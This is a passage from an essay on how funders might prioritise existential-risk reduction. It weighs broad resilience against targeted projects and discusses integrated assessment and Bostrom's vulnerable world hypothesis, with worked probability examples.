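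This reverses the usual preference for neglected fields, because improving a driver of this kind does the most good where many others are already spending. As budgets for reducing existential risk grow, improving such a driver becomes more attractive and adding one more ordinary project becomes less so.

### The argument for broad work

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think that researchers concentrate too much on sudden events that could kill everybody. They describe risk as a product of three terms:

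Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is how far the hazard can reach that weakness. Liu and colleagues warn that dealing with one hazard may barely lower the total risk if many other paths lead to the same outcome. With ten independent risks of 2 per cent each, removing one lowers the total from 18.3 to 16.6 per cent, and so does making society a tenth less vulnerable to all ten.

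This argument is weaker if most of the danger comes from one source. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, out of a total of one in six, so eliminating that risk alone would cut the total by more than half. So much of the disagreement between supporters of broad and targeted work is about whether the total comes from many dangers or only a few.

Liu and colleagues also worry that a simple technical fix gives politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms. That could happen, but a fix that works still reduces the danger. A funder would need some evidence that reform was otherwise likely before rejecting the fix for this reason.

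Broad work can also protect against dangers that nobody has thought of, and *A Critique of The Precipice* makes this argument for resilience. Before 2008, banks trusted their own calculations and left themselves badly exposed to rare events. Funders who rely on uncertain estimates of existential risk might make the same mistake. The essay recommends first protecting what people need to survive, such as water, food, medicine and shelter, and what they need to rebuild, such as energy and preserved knowledge. Funders would turn to specific risks once resilience had reached an acceptable level, which the essay does not define. The essay acknowledges that this approach is brutal, because it accepts that a catastrophe may kill a large part of humanity. If unidentified dangers make up a third of total risk, work on a condition that affects every danger equally is worth 50% more than an estimate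 based only on known risks would suggest.

However, Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, consider resilience useful against every catastrophe except those that kill everyone at the start. Their examples of these exceptions include a takeover by superintelligent AI, and Ord estimates that AI is the largest single risk. Some resilience measures may also add little to existing protection. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that purpose-built shelters would have a limited effect because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some protection.

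Where resilience does work, its benefits add up across risks. A nuclear war, an asteroid impact and a volcanic eruption could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so food stockpiles and ways of growing food locally would help after any of them. Strengthening parts of the electricity grid helps against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, but not against most other dangers.

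Baum and Barrett add that a funder needs less precise estimates when one action reduces several risks. Suppose two risks total 6 percentage points, but nobody knows which is 5 points and which is 1. A project that cuts each risk by 1% of its size lowers the total by 0.06 points either way. A project that cuts only the first risk, by 1.5% of its size, lowers the total by 0.075 points if that risk is the larger one and 0.015 if it is the smaller, or 0.045 on average. The funder still needs a rough estimate of the total to compare the broad project with projects that address neither risk.

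### The argument for targeted work

Ord called his own idea of risk factors "a dangerous observation". Almost anything people value, including education, might lower existential risk a little. People who care about existential risk could therefore end up doing generic good works that already have plenty of support, and lose the advantage of setting priorities. They might also convince themselves that whatever they already wanted to do is the best way to protect humanity's future.

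An extra dollar can do relatively little good when spent on a large factor. Suppose the world spends $5 trillion a year on education and $50 million on a neglected risk, and education accounts for 2 percentage points of total risk while the neglected risk accounts for 0.01. Education accounts for 200 times as much risk but already gets 100,000 times as much money. If returns are logarithmic and the two are equally tractable, the next dollar does 500 times as much good when spent on the neglected risk.

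But few donors would give to education as a whole. A donor might instead fund a course that teaches biologists about dangerous research, and the world spends very little on such courses. Ord thought that some opportunities can be a hundred times better than others, and an unusually good broad project could outdo a mediocre targeted one. He also saw a drawback in ignoring risk factors, because people who think only about separate risks become too insular.

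Results are often clearer for targeted work. NASA can compare the number of asteroids it has found with an estimate of the total. A donor who pays for talks between rival governments may never learn whether the talks changed anything, and so may keep funding a programme that doesn't work. However, clear results are only useful if they bear on a large enough danger. A donor can't learn from even a perfect count of asteroids whether the money would have done more good if spent on pandemics.

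Broad changes can also do harm in more ways. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that global coordination can create new dangers if it makes countries more dependent on one another and nobody manages the connections well. A chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* calls the danger that measures against existential risk do more harm than good "response risk". It argues that this danger is high in current existential risk research, and that researchers should be open about their assumptions and make their decisions more democratically.

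Projects that target a single risk can have side effects too. Liu and colleagues describe how AI surveillance could catch someone engineering a pandemic but also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. The same technology might reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which could tempt a rival to strike first. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, restrictions on movement during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but also hinder terrorists.

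A funder can also work on a cluster of risks that share a cause. Baum and Barrett describe a proposal for a single international treaty on all catastrophic risks from new technologies. It would set common rules for laboratory safety, scientific publication and public consultation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest restricting access to dangerous information, which could prevent many kinds of attack by small groups. Such work covers more dangers than a project against one virus, and its results are easier to check than those of an effort to improve relations between governments.

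### Counting every effect of an action

Baum and Barrett want researchers to stop listing risks and treating each one separately. Their approach, called integrated assessment, evaluates an action by its effect on the probability of any global catastrophe:

Cost-effectiveness = (probability without the action − probability with it) ÷ cost

The severity of a global catastrophe cancels out of this formula if it is the same for every action, though Baum and Barrett acknowledge that real catastrophes differ in severity. This measure scores broad and targeted work the same way, adding for every risk a project lowers and subtracting for every risk it raises.

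The funder must then choose the most valuable set of projects that fits within the budget, which mathematicians call a knapsack problem. Suppose a funder has $10 million. Project A costs $6 million and removes 7 basis points of risk, while projects B and C cost $5 million each and remove 5 basis points each. A is the most cost-effective, but funding it leaves too little for B or C. The best choice is to fund B and C, which together remove 10 basis points, provided their effects don't overlap.

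The sizes of the risks matter most when an action lowers some risks and raises others. Baum and Barrett's main example is the decision to launch a superintelligent AI, which might cause a catastrophe or, if its goals were safe, prevent many others. Suppose the launch carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and would otherwise remove every other danger. Launching is then safer than never launching if the other dangers total 15 per cent, but more dangerous if they total 5 per cent. Waiting may be best if a delay would make the AI much safer without adding much risk from elsewhere.

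The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum and Barrett founded, bases its work on integrated assessment. A full assessment of 20 possible actions and seven risks would require 140 estimates of how each action affects each risk, and there are also 190 pairs of actions that might help or hinder each other. Most of these estimates would be guesses. A funder could start with the few interactions that seem large enough to change its choice.

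Baum and Barrett also want researchers to talk to the people who would have to act. Researchers can drop an action from the list if officials can't take it. If officials are reluctant, the effort of persuading them becomes part of the action's cost. Some broad work needs little persuasion because it has other benefits. People may save energy to lower their bills, or walk instead of driving to stay healthy, and reduce several environmental risks without thinking about them. Such work is easier to spread, but the people who benefit may also pay for it without a donor's help.

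### Stronger government and the danger of tyranny

The most ambitious proposal for broad protection is also among the most dangerous. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it.

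Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long or removed the materials from every home. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people today. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so many of these disasters would not be existential. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

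He identifies two gaps in government. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Closing the first gap would take extremely effective policing, and closing the second would take strong global governance. Preventing some dangers would require only one of these. Worldwide policing of individuals would not stop two governments from attacking each other, and could make war worse by giving each government more control over its people. Preventing attacks with a biological weapon that anyone could make would require both, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

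Bostrom describes one form the policing might take, in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would scan for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check whatever it flagged. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

Such a system could protect humanity from many dangers at once, including some that nobody has foreseen. It could also help a despot crush every rebellion or let an intolerant majority control how everyone lives. Under a world government, no rival state would be left to oppose such a regime.

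Permanent tyranny of this kind would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the other risks total 15 per cent, stronger government would halve them, and permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. Stronger government then lowers total risk only if it adds less than about an 8 per cent chance of such tyranny. If the other risks total only 3 per cent, the limit is about 1.5 per cent. People who agree about how dangerous governments are may therefore still disagree about surveillance because their estimates of the other risks differ.

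Bostrom does not say whether more surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall. He says only that the vulnerable world hypothesis is a considerable reason to want both, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his argument, defends him against the charge that he offers a universal remedy, noting that he discusses the dangers of both himself.

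Bostrom doubts that it would work to wait for clear evidence of a black ball before building a surveillance system. Governments have failed for decades to remove the well-known danger of nuclear war, and a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery could spread online within hours. States could instead build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce that danger, though nobody knows how well this safeguard would hold up against a determined government.

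He suggests starting with partial measures where black balls seem most likely. In biology, these include background checks for some laboratory staff, better tracking of equipment, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Suppose such measures cut the risk from engineered pandemics by a third. Ord puts that risk at one in 30, so the measures would lower a total risk of 15 per cent by about one percentage point, with little danger of tyranny. The worldwide system that halves every risk would be better only if its chance of producing permanent tyranny was below about 7 per cent.
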